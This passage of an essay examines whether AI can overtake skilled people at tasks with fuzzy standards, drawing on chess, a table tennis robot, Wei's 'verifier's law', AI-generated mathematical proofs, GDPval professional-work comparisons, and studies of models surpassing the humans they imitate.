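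AI took about as long to advance from amateur level in other games as it did in chess. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, poker programs took 18 years, from 1997 to 2015, to go from better than average to unbeatable at a two-player version with fixed bet sizes. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) gives about 21 years from beginner to high professional level. Korzekwa (2020) tabulates the same dates but labels the end of that period "superhuman". That seems generous, because some people still ranked above AlphaStar in 2019, when it ranked above 99.8% of active players.

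Chess programs were still improving in 2020, and AI Impacts knew of no upper limit. The best program was then rated 3558, while the highest human rating ever recorded was 2882. Taken at face value, that 676-point lead means the program would score about 98% against the highest-rated human in history. Chess results can show the full size of such a lead because the rules determine who wins, whereas inconsistent judging could hide much of a similar lead in work with fuzzy standards.

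### A clear score and a physical body

Table tennis has as clear a winner as chess, but the player also has to see and hit a ball. Ace, a table tennis robot built by Sony's research division, therefore helps separate the difficulty of a fuzzy standard from the difficulty of acting in the physical world.

Ace learns to rally by reinforcement learning in simulation. The simulator models how the ball flies, bounces off the table and leaves the racket, and each model combines physics equations with a learned correction. For serves, a separate program searches the simulator for motions that should trouble an opponent, and the team tries them on the real robot and drops the ones that fail. In a match, nine cameras track the ball's position and three other camera systems measure its spin.

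In April 2025, Ace won three of five matches against elite players but lost to two professionals, results published in *Nature* a year later (Sony AI, 2026). Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that between February and April 2026 Ace played eight professionals with current or past world rankings and won at least one match against seven of them. It won every match against the best known, Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist who once ranked fifth in the world.

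Ace's record is uneven. It won all its matches against three of the four women and most of those against the fourth. Of the four men, one lost every match to Ace, another won half, a third won two-thirds and the fourth won them all. Matches against half of the players were internal tests without outside umpires. Hirano guessed that Ace could rank in the top ten among women and about 50th among men. So Ace plays at a professional level but is not yet superhuman. Almost all the players were facing it for the first time, and the Go example shows that people can take a while to find a machine's weaknesses.

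The team couldn't improve Ace through simulation alone. Ace had to play stronger and stronger people so the team could learn what their shots were like. The team used data from those matches to correct the simulator and choose the shots for practice. The engineers also removed more than 4 kilograms from the robot, fitted stronger motors, and added a reward for moving early to where the ball would be. Even then, the professionals could put far more spin on the ball. The team could direct this work because a clear score let them tell whether each change helped, but the score didn't make attempts on the real table any easier to run.

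### What makes a task easy to practise?

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), Wei turned the lesson of games and programming into a rule. His "verifier's law" holds that how easily developers can train AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He listed five conditions:

- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees what a good solution is.
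- **Fast to verify:** checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- **Scalable to verify:** many solutions can go through the check at once.
- **Low noise:** the result of the check closely follows the real quality.
- **Continuous reward:** it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

His reason is that training consists of very many small adjustments. When the conditions hold, a model can make many adjustments, and each one carries a lot of information. He also pointed out that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing for it. Reading a program to see whether it works is tedious, but once somebody has written good tests, anyone can check new attempts in seconds.

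Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a passage reposted by Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI. Karpathy asks how far an AI system can practise a task. The environment must be *resettable*, so that the system can start a new attempt, *efficient*, so that it can make many attempts, and *rewardable*, so that an automated process can score each one. Wei's list is about checking an attempt, while Karpathy's also covers the time and effort needed to make one. The difference matters in cooking, because a dish that takes seconds to taste can take an hour to make.

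| Condition | Chess | Programming | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes | Mostly, for whether the program works | Only for plain faults, such as burnt onions |
| Fast to verify | Yes | Usually | Yes, one spoonful |
| Scalable to verify | Yes | Yes | No, tasters tire and fill up |
| Low noise | Yes | As good as the tests | No |
| Continuous reward | Yes, by averaging many games | Yes, by the share of tests passed | Yes, by the share of tasters who prefer it |
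| Resettable | Yes | Yes | Nearly, with fresh ingredients |
| Efficient | Millions of attempts a day | Many thousands a day | A few a day for each cook |
| Rewardable automatically | Yes | Yes | No, unless a model predicts tasters' opinions |

Soup offers more of what games provided than one might expect. It is easy to remake, quick to taste and simple to rank. But the number of attempts is limited, the judgements are noisy, and a person has to make them. Money and robots could allow more attempts, and more tasters could reduce the noise.

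Programming looks much closer to chess because tests can check objectively whether a program works. But those tests don't measure how easy the program will be to maintain, and training against them does little to make programs more maintainable.

### Is the "law" more than a summary of past successes?

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. He also noted that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet his first four conditions, and that a benchmark that didn't meet them would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence a good deal, because if researchers mostly test AI on checkable tasks, most of its recorded successes will be on checkable tasks whether or not checkability helps. To support the law, we would also need to know how AI does on fuzzy tasks of similar difficulty.

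The claim that AI will solve every solvable and checkable task also can't be proven wrong if it has no date, because a defender can say that any unsolved task was never solvable or will be solved later. Elsewhere in the post, Wei made the claim testable by giving a rough date. He said he believed that any solvable problem with all five properties would be solved within the next few years.

The history of chess shows that Wei's law is little help in predicting when AI will pass humans. Chess met nearly all the law's conditions in 1957, as it does now, but programs took 49 years to pass the best players. Both the computers and the programs had to improve first. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared versions of a leading chess program and attributed 30–50% of recent progress to more computing power and the rest to better algorithms. But Wei's law is about training, and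 early chess programs hardly learned at all. Programs advanced much faster once they could learn by self-play, as Wei would expect.

AI also acquired some skills without an obvious verifier. Models learned to write fluent letters and draw convincing pictures before anyone had a program that could tell a good letter from a bad one. This arguably still fits the law, because predicting the next word is a checkable task: the training text contains the real next word. But that task (predicting what people wrote) is different from the one we care about (writing well). Some fuzzy tasks might have a checkable substitute that is good enough, but we can't use the law to identify which ones do.

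The condition about continuous reward is the most informative of the five, though Wei treated it as easy to meet. He suggested averaging many pass-or-fail results to get a graded score. This works when a model sometimes succeeds. If it never does, the average stays at zero however many attempts it makes, and it can't learn which ones came close. Someone trying to break a good cipher, for example, can check a guessed key in a moment, but a wrong key gives no hint about the right one.

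The causal part of the law seems sound, since self-play shows how fast, reliable scores make practice more useful. The prediction that AI will solve everything checkable is harder to assess. A fair test would list checkable problems and fuzzy tasks of similar difficulty in advance, then count how many of each AI could do by a set date. Nobody seems to have run such a test, but mathematics in 2026 came fairly close to an unplanned one.

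### Proofs without understanding

Mathematicians listed open problems long before AI could attempt them. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of seven. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, describes a rapid series of results by AI. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. In September, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, one of the seven prize problems, and in October it released hundreds of further solutions. On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

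The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Volunteers confirmed that the code compiled and used two tools to check that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis rather than an easier variant. They then ran the proof through several independent checking programs. Two of those programs come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, so few tasks have had a better verifier.

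Experts hadn't expected this so soon. Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that about five weeks earlier Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had said AI couldn't touch the Riemann hypothesis and suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Someone who ignored the mathematics and asked only whether a computer could check the answer would have made a better forecast. That is evidence for Wei's law, although a few spectacular successes don't show how many checkable problems AI has failed to solve.

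Zador, a neuroscientist, likens the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's chess because both came from searching more possibilities than a person could. He mapped five proofs written in Lean, and the Riemann proof had steps in the most fields of mathematics, 12 of 35. He sorted the steps into fields automatically and warns that he is not a mathematician, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

But hardly anyone can say why the hypothesis is true. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge released no readable paper, and a written version would run to about 60,000 pages. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

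Mathematicians had anticipated this problem. In September, soon after the Navier–Stokes proof, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presented a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. Famous problems were useful landmarks because a solution used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook.

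The declaration describes a clear test in a field with a fuzzy aim. Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but people can disagree indefinitely about whether it is illuminating. When only people proved theorems, valid proofs were usually illuminating too, because a person could rarely find one without understanding something new. A machine that searches for valid proofs doesn't have to understand anything new to find one. Design could have the same problem if developers trained a model to make web pages that sell more, since a page can sell well by confusing buyers about the price.

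Not everyone thinks the loss is serious. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies that the idea of mathematical understanding has always changed. Some human proofs already run to thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb, and he sees nothing wrong with a whole community having to work out what a machine has found. De Toffoli and Duede disagree and argue that a proof should be something people can grasp and share.

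Chess gives Nguyen some support. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated player in history, called AlphaZero his "hero", and commentators saw its influence in his games, so people can learn from a machine that explains nothing. But a chess game lasts perhaps 60 moves, and a grandmaster can replay it in an afternoon. Tao wanted mathematicians to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for "digestion", his term for explaining a result until it has "its right proof rather than its first proof". Lean can't check whether a proof is the right one in that sense, because that depends on what other mathematicians find clear and useful.

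## Does a closing gap mean that AI will overtake?

Go programs went from the level of strong amateurs to beating the world's top player in about six years. Many people expect AI to follow a similar path in writing, design and perhaps cooking. Their argument usually goes like this:

1. AI trails skilled people by a shrinking margin.
2. The causes of the shrinking will continue.
3. Nothing special stops progress at the human level.
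4. So AI will pass skilled people.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he compared AI progress to a train that might not slow down at "Humanville Station". He also borrowed the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that the difference between a village idiot and Einstein looks enormous to people but covers only a short stretch of a scale that runs from mice to minds far beyond Einstein's. If the human range is that short, a machine that enters it should soon pass the top. Chess fits this picture badly, because programs took 49 years to go from beginner to champion, although they kept improving after that.

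A shrinking gap between AI and humans doesn't prove much by itself, because a gap that halves every year shrinks forever without reaching zero. The argument that AI will overtake humans therefore depends heavily on the claim that nothing stops progress at the human level, and that claim is hard to check in cooking or design.

### Professional work, judged blind

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is one test of whether the margin is shrinking. Professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors, turned their own work into tasks for it. They had 14 years of experience on average. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished work, such as a slide deck, a spreadsheet or a short video. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

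Other experts from the same occupation then read the request and ranked unlabelled human and AI versions of the work. A comparison took more than an hour. The researchers ran each model three times on each of 220 tasks and had three experts grade each attempt, for 1,980 comparisons per model. The graders considered style and layout as well as correctness, so the standard of success was partly fuzzy. Human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time.

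Graders rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models in the paper, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Claude did particularly well on appearance, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. GPT-4o, released in spring 2024, had scored 12.4%, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. Patwardhan and colleagues described the progress of OpenAI's models as roughly linear.

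Scores varied widely around the average. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 48% on slides but only 14% on plain text. This shows that AI can be close to professionals in one kind of work and far behind in another, although the tasks in the two formats also differed, so it doesn't show that the model was worse at prose than at slides. The test also leaves out physical work and tasks that need much tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people can't fully put into words, which excludes most of what a cook or a cabinetmaker does.

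### Two futures for the same four numbers

Anyone looking at those results in 2025 could see that AI was nearing the level of the professionals, but the trend didn't show what would happen when it got there. An invented example makes the difficulty clearer. Suppose that four generations of an AI designer win 10%, 20%, 32% and 42% of blind comparisons with professional designers. On the Elo scale, which is the rating scale used in chess, a win rate *w* below one half means that the AI trails by

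400 × log₁₀((1 − *w*) / *w*)

points. The AI designer therefore trails by about 382 points, then 241, 131 and 56.

A straight line that rises by 10.7 percentage points per generation fits these win rates to within one point. If this trend continues, the next generation will win 53% and the one after that 63%. But an S-shaped curve that levels off at 50% fits just as well. On that curve, the win rate divided by its distance from 50% grows by a factor of 2.7 each generation.

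| Generation | Observed win rate | Straight line | S-curve with a limit of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 21% | 20% |
| 3 | 32% | 31% | 32% |
| 4 | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| 5 | | 53% | 47% |
| 6 | | 63% | 49% |

Even results from the fifth generation might not distinguish the two curves, which are only 6 points apart at that stage. With 200 comparisons, chance alone typically moves a win rate near 50% by about 3.5 points. By the sixth generation the curves are 14 points apart, a difference that is hard to mistake for chance.

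The choice of scale also affects which forecast seems natural. The AI designer's progress is steady when measured in percentages but slowing when measured in Elo points, with gains of 141, 110 and 75. If each gain continued to be about 33 points smaller than the one before, the AI would gain another 42 points and then 9, and would end up 5 points behind the professionals.

Progress could plausibly level off at parity with human professionals. A model that learned to copy professional designers perfectly would make work that nobody could tell from theirs, so it would win half of its comparisons with them. Whether learning from human work imposes such a limit is a separate question.

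### What happened after 2025

In GDPval, the scores kept rising. The later figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

| Model | Released | AI work as good or better | Human work better |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Spring 2024 | 12.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5 | Summer 2025 | 38.8% | 61.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Summer 2025 | 47.6% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% | 29.1% |
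| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% | 17.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | 15.1% |

This score counts ties as wins for the AI, so an AI that was level with people would score above 50% if there were any ties. If a fifth of comparisons were ties, for example, each side would win 40% and the AI would score 60%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists wins separately from wins plus ties. Still, graders preferred the human work to GPT-5.5's in only 15.1% of comparisons. If GPT-5.5 were no better than the professionals, it would have won no more than 15.1% either, and at least about 70% of comparisons would have been ties, which seems unlikely.

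OpenAI's two announcements give these percentages without describing the graders. But a later conference poster from the researchers behind the test, again titled *GDPval*, also reports several models above the 50% line against industry experts, with the best at roughly 74%.

In this case the line that crossed was the better guide, but it crossed the level of experienced professionals, which is well short of superhuman performance. Each AI version competed with one person's work, and the best people in that occupation might have done better. The human work in the comparison also stays the same from year to year, while real professionals get better tools. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, notes that an AI artist might be much faster than a human artist of 2015 but hardly faster than one in late 2022, who could also use image generators.

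The small gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 could be an effect of the grading rather than a new plateau. If graders disagreed only because of random errors, and there were no ties, their 71% agreement would mean that each was right about 82% of the time, which would also be the highest win rate a model could reach. Ties complicate this calculation, but a model that already scores in the eighties may not have much room to show further improvement.

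Comparisons by AI judges suggest a much larger lead. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of GDPval with a rotating panel of leading models as judges. In June 2026 it set the human level at 1,000 Elo points. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 1,760 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,748. Taken literally, a 760-point lead means the judges would prefer Fable 5's work to the human work 99% of the time.

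There is reason to doubt this. The same table rates GPT-5.5 at 1,494, which implies that it would beat the human work in about 94% of comparisons. Yet OpenAI's April figure for wins and ties combined was only 84.9%. The models had different tools in the two versions of the test, which may explain part of the difference. AI judges may also favour the kind of work AI models produce.

The newest scores are less useful for comparing AI with people. Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* in November with 1,866 points, but the company had by then fixed the scale to an AI model's score. The ratings therefore show which model is ahead, but not how far any model is from a professional.

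### Will the causes last?

Part of the gap in 2025 came from obvious faults. Claude Opus 4.1 lost most often because it hadn't fully followed the instructions, and GPT-5 because of bad formatting. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 made had stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to check its work and look at its pages as images, the squares disappeared, the share of slide decks with glaring errors fell from 86% to 64%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

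That kind of gain happens only once, because a model can't remove the same black squares again. Design judges tend to agree about obvious faults and disagree about style, so the last part of a gap may differ in kind from the first. A model might quickly go from making ugly web pages to making acceptable ones, then take much longer to make pages better than a good designer's, or never do so.

On the other hand, avoiding faults may be enough to overtake people, because people make mistakes too. Suppose a human cook and a robot cook have equally good taste, but the human spoils one dish in ten and the robot spoils none. The robot wins every comparison with a spoiled dish and half of the rest:

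0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

The AI wins 55% of the time because it spoils fewer dishes, though it is no better at flavour. This advantage would mostly disappear against the very best chefs, who rarely spoil a dish.

Giving models more time to reason, and not just fixing their faults, improved their work in GDPval. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reports that some extra training also raised the score of an experimental version of GPT-5. Developers can therefore often raise a score once they can measure it and decide that it matters.

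But a newer model can get worse at one kind of work while it gets better at others, particularly if its developers have other priorities. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the company's version of GDPval, a test of office work. Astra did better on other such tests, but on this one it took only 24 steps per task, compared with Sol's 45.

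For office work, it seems reasonable to expect the causes of the closing gap to last for some years. The case is weaker for work judged by taste. To build an AI that makes better soup, for example, a developer needs a good way to score soup, and nobody has shown that there is one as useful as the result of a game is in chess.

### Is there room above the best humans?

*We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* argues that the human brain probably doesn't set the upper limit for any particular task. A cheap smartphone, for example, can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime. Multiplication isn't very difficult, but evolution didn't shape the brain for it. The essay suggests that AI advances fastest at tasks that the human brain is poorly suited to, though it allows that human ability might be close to a limit in some areas.

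*Headroom* is the difference between the best human performance and the best possible performance. Grace lists several kinds of task that seem to have little of it. People can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a machine can only draw with a careful player. Grace estimates that forks are "already 95% as good as they can be", since most of their value comes from having prongs on a handle. Weather forecasting also has little headroom, but because it is so difficult that AI probably can't forecast much further ahead than people can.

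Other tasks seem to have plenty of headroom. Grace expects a lot where people use inefficient methods, as in mental arithmetic, and where finishing twice as fast is twice as good. Contests also leave room for improvement, because a better player can keep winning however good the opponent is. But if all sides improve, nobody ends up better off. Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, though she regards the question as open.

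AI can sometimes overtake people even when there is little room to improve on their work. For example, a machine could make forks that are very slightly better than any human design. But few people would have reason to care about a lead that small, and it might never show up in the results if judges are inconsistent.

### Forecasting, persuasion and choosing experiments

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar argument in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued that chess is unusual, and that there are few real-world mental tasks on which AI can far outperform people. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They reasoned that chance limits performance in these tasks, and that people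 are already near that limit.

Forecasting results from 2026 are mixed. AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before, according to the news agency AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). In a separate comparison, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. Ben Wilson considers this a statistical tie in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The gap was 20 points in the spring of 2025 and similarly small in the spring of 2026.

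These results show AI catching up very quickly, but Narayanan and Kapoor wrote specifically about teams, and the bots haven't clearly beaten a professional team. If both sides are near the limit that chance imposes, we would expect the gap to fall to almost nothing and stay there, as it did for two seasons. We would see much the same if the bots were about to pull ahead. As with the two curves in the invented example, the next few rounds should help show which is happening.

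Persuasion is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't necessarily against the giver's interests, so the result doesn't directly contradict their prediction. But it undermines their reasoning, because AI couldn't have raised nearly three times as much if canvassers had been near the limit of what persuasion can do.

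In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 recruited experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. Participants designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. This separates judgement about what to try from programming skill. Compared with the best human attempt at each problem, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient in its use of computing power for experiments.

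The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that growth was steady, a model took about 3.6 months to go from matching the best of those experts to being 2.3 times as efficient. The models showed no sign of stalling for long at the human level. The 24 experts may not have included the best researchers in the field, but the comparison was demanding because the model had to compete with the best attempt on each problem, not one person's average.

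Like Go, all of this work needs judgement that people find hard to put into rules. A good forecaster weighs rumours against polls, and a good researcher has a feeling for which experiment is worth running. But each task has a measurable result. An election has a winner, a canvasser raises a certain amount of money, and an experiment uses a known amount of computing power. A novel's only such result is its sales, which most critics would not accept as the standard.

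Of the three, persuasion is probably the closest to cooking, because success depends on how people respond. Counting donations is a bit like counting diners who finish their soup. But a persuader can change approach in the middle of a conversation when an argument fails, whereas a cook usually finds out that a soup is bad only after serving it. Forecasting and research are mostly evidence about whether AI can acquire good judgement at all, and only indirectly about taste.

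### How much better could a soup, a chair or a logo be?

Nobody has measured the headroom in these things, so what follows is partly guesswork.

Some qualities of a soup, such as saltiness, have a best level, beyond which more makes it worse. A good chef already gets close to the right amount of salt for most guests, and a machine that measured it to the milligram would make no difference they could taste. Suppose diners give the best human soup 8.5 out of 10 on average, and would give the best possible soup 9. Suppose also that the score a diner gives to the same soup varies from one tasting to the next with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between the two soups' scores then has a standard deviation of about 2.1, so the best possible soup would win only about 59% of comparisons, even though no cook could improve on it.

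There may be more room to improve on human cooks when making soup for one person at a time. A restaurant serves everyone roughly the same soup, a compromise between people who like it sharp and people who like it mild. A grandmother who has cooked for her family for forty years can do better, because she knows who dislikes celery. An AI system that remembered the tastes of thousands of diners could tailor soup to each of them on a scale that no human cook could. That advantage would come from knowing more about the diners, and a chef with the same notes could use that knowledge too.

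A chair is closer to Grace's fork. It has to hold a person's weight at a comfortable height without wobbling, and furniture makers solved most of that long ago. Michael Thonet's bentwood café chair dates from 1859 and is still on sale. People may buy it partly out of fondness for old cafés, but if much better chairs were possible, one would probably have replaced it by now. The joints have almost no room for improvement, because a dovetail that already fits without a gap can't fit much better. Comfort could improve more, since bodies differ but most chairs come in one size, and so could appearance. A machine might also make an equally good chair for a tenth of the price, which would matter a great deal to buyers but wouldn't be better craftsmanship.

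Readability is the crisp part of logo design, and it has a clear limit. Once people can read a logo on a phone screen, making it more readable adds little. Much of the remaining value lies in standing out from competitors, which is the kind of contest where Grace expects headroom. An AI system could keep beating human designers at this. But if every bakery in town had a brilliant new logo from the same system, none of them would stand out more than before.

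Speed could also improve the quality of AI-designed logos. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that models completed GDPval tasks about 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts, without counting the time people spend checking and correcting the work. In the time a designer takes to prepare three sketches, an AI system could prepare several hundred. The best of those could be better than the designer's best, even if the system's typical sketch is worse. But somebody has to find that best sketch, and a client with poor taste may well pick the wrong one.

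## Can a model trained on human work become better than its teachers?

AI models learn first from text, pictures and designs that people made, so one might expect them to equal their teachers at best. An apprentice who copies everything a chef does, including the mistakes, will cook exactly as well as the chef.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, accept that imitating people can make a model competent at many things. But they doubt that imitation alone can make it superhuman in many important fields. Having experts rate the model's work usually sets an "impenetrable ceiling" too, they argue, because the model can't learn a better method if the raters don't appreciate it. They think a model needs rewards that come from the consequences of its actions to go further, such as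 a pupil's exam results if it is tutoring.

On Silver and Sutton's view, an expert who reads a cake recipe and guesses how good the cake will be can hold a model back. But a person who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty is describing a consequence, which they count as a proper reward. A model could perhaps learn this way to bake better than any human baker, if enough people tasted its cakes, including the bad ones.

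Learning to imitate people doesn't strictly limit a model to their abilities either. Suppose a web page lists products of two large prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The author only had to multiply, which is easy, but a model would have to factor each product to predict the page perfectly, which is extremely hard and something the author couldn't do. Real models are far from perfect, though, and one that can't factor large numbers will predict that page badly, so the example doesn't show that imitation actually produces superhuman ability.

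In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023), the economist Tom Cunningham describes five ways a model trained to imitate people could outperform them. It could be more consistent than people, copy a different specialist on each topic, and combine what several people know. It could also notice patterns that people missed, or use knowledge that people have but can't express. Cunningham found little clear evidence of superhuman performance at the time, partly because many tests treat human answers as correct, so a better answer would count as wrong.

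### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose nine judges each pick the better of two soups 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least five of them are, which happens with probability

Σ C(9, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(9 − *k*) ≈ 0.73

where *k* runs from 5 to 9, and C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of nine. So the majority is right 73% of the time, and with 99 such judges it would be right about 98% of the time. But if all nine make the same mistakes, perhaps because they all learned at the same cookery school, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Voting can even make things worse. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority of nine independent judges is right 27% of the time.

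A model trained on the judges' answers can behave like one judge or like the majority. If it picks each answer as often as it appears in the data, it will be right 60% of the time. If it always gives the most common answer, it will be right 73% of the time. Users control this with a setting called *temperature*. The program usually raises each answer's probability to the power 1/*τ*, where *τ* is the temperature, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

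For example, a model might give three chess moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. At a temperature of 1 it plays them in those proportions. At 0.5 it plays the first move 66% of the time, and at 0.1 it plays it more than 99% of the time.

### Better than the chess players it copied

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transcendence*, which seems to be the first controlled demonstration of a model outperforming the people it imitates. They trained three models on records of human games from Lichess, a free chess website. One used only games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. Each model learned only to predict the next character in the written record of a game. They didn't give it a view of the board, the rules or any information about which moves were good.

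Each model then played 300 games against a chess program set to three levels of strength. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500. That is 500 points above the strongest players in the first model's training data, and by the usual rating formula, a player with that lead would win about 95% of the points against them. This is a large gain from imitation alone, although 1500 is only an average rating on Lichess.

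In theory, a model that imitates a group of players perfectly can't outperform the best of them at a temperature of 1. It chooses each move as often as the group does, so its expected score is the average of the players' expected scores, which can't be higher than the highest of them. A low temperature removes this limit by turning the model's choice into something like a majority vote.

The advantage came mostly from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This makes sense because a weak player often plays reasonably until one blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the most common move is usually not a blunder.

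The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not beat its teachers. Zhang and colleagues found that the moves in its training games were less varied, and they suggest that this is why. A player rated 1000 may be roughly a 1500 player who makes extra random mistakes, but random mistakes don't explain the difference between a 1500 player and a 2000 player. Stronger players tend to share the same gaps in their understanding, and a vote among them can't fill those gaps. Zhang and colleagues also state that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

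### What averaging does to taste

Some parts of cooking and writing resemble these chess games. If nine cooks each estimate how much salt a dish needs, and their errors are independent and typically about 3 grams, the average of their estimates will typically be off by about 1 gram. A model that favours common choices will also avoid most spelling mistakes, burnt onions and characters whose names change halfway through a story.

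But an uncommon choice isn't always a mistake. Suppose 30 out of 100 novelists would open a particular story with the weather, and the other 70 would each open it a different way. At a very low temperature, a model that had learned from them would always open with the weather. It would avoid some terrible openings, but it would also miss the best one. Many stories written this way would also resemble each other, so even a good opening would soon seem stale.

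Raising the temperature brings back the variety but also the mistakes, because a low temperature suppresses rare choices whether they are brilliant or blunders. So averaging should help a model most when its work is compared with careless or average human work, and least when it is compared with the best, whose authors make few mistakes and whose readers value their unusual choices.

### Combining what different people know

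An imitator can also gain by copying different people on different topics. Cunningham points out that a model asked about fish tends to answer like somebody who studies fish, because those people write much of the text about fish. This works when the people who write most about a topic know most about it, but it fails in astrology, where a model asked about the character of Virgos may answer like an astrologer. A cooking model might have the same problem with miracle diets.

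*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of combination with invented facts about fictional people and places. The researchers trained small language models on the writing of simulated experts, each with some correct beliefs and some false ones. In the first experiment, each expert was right about only 20% of the facts, but a model trained on 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. This was possible because the experts made different mistakes. If 20 experts give the right answer and the other 80 are spread over dozens of wrong ones, the right answer is still the most common.

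In the second experiment, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts, but wrote mostly about the areas it knew. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. In the third experiment, the model had to answer questions that no single expert could, because each question required combining facts from two experts. The model got 34% of these right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When the researchers let it write out the intermediate step, it got more than 60% right.

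Combining many people's knowledge can make a model better overall than any one person without making it the best at anything. Cunningham distinguishes between beating the best individual across all questions and beating whoever is best at each question. For example, a robot might be almost as good at pastry as the best pastry chef and almost as good at sushi as the best sushi chef. It could beat every human chef over a ten-course menu that covered many cuisines, while losing each course to a specialist.

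The most interesting possibility for cooking is that a model might invent a dish no specialist would have thought of. A model trained on recipes in many languages has learned from both Korean fermentation and French pastry, which few cooks have mastered together. But unlike two facts about a fictional town, which combine into an answer that is definitely right, two good flavours may taste awful together, so somebody still has to taste the result.

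Another of Cunningham's mechanisms relies on a computer having different assumptions from people about what patterns to expect. Research since the 1950s has found that simple statistical formulas beat experts at some medical judgements based on a few measurements. But the formulas had to be fitted to what actually happened to patients, and Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model beating people in this way.

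### Knowing people's tastes better than they do

People can often recognise what they like without being able to describe it. Suppose a diner has scored hundreds of soups, and lemon raises her scores by 2 points, butter raises them by 1 and garlic lowers them by 1. She believes she loves garlic and has never thought about lemon. If she designed her ideal soup, she would choose butter and garlic, which together add nothing. A model fitted to her scores would choose butter and lemon, which add 3 points.

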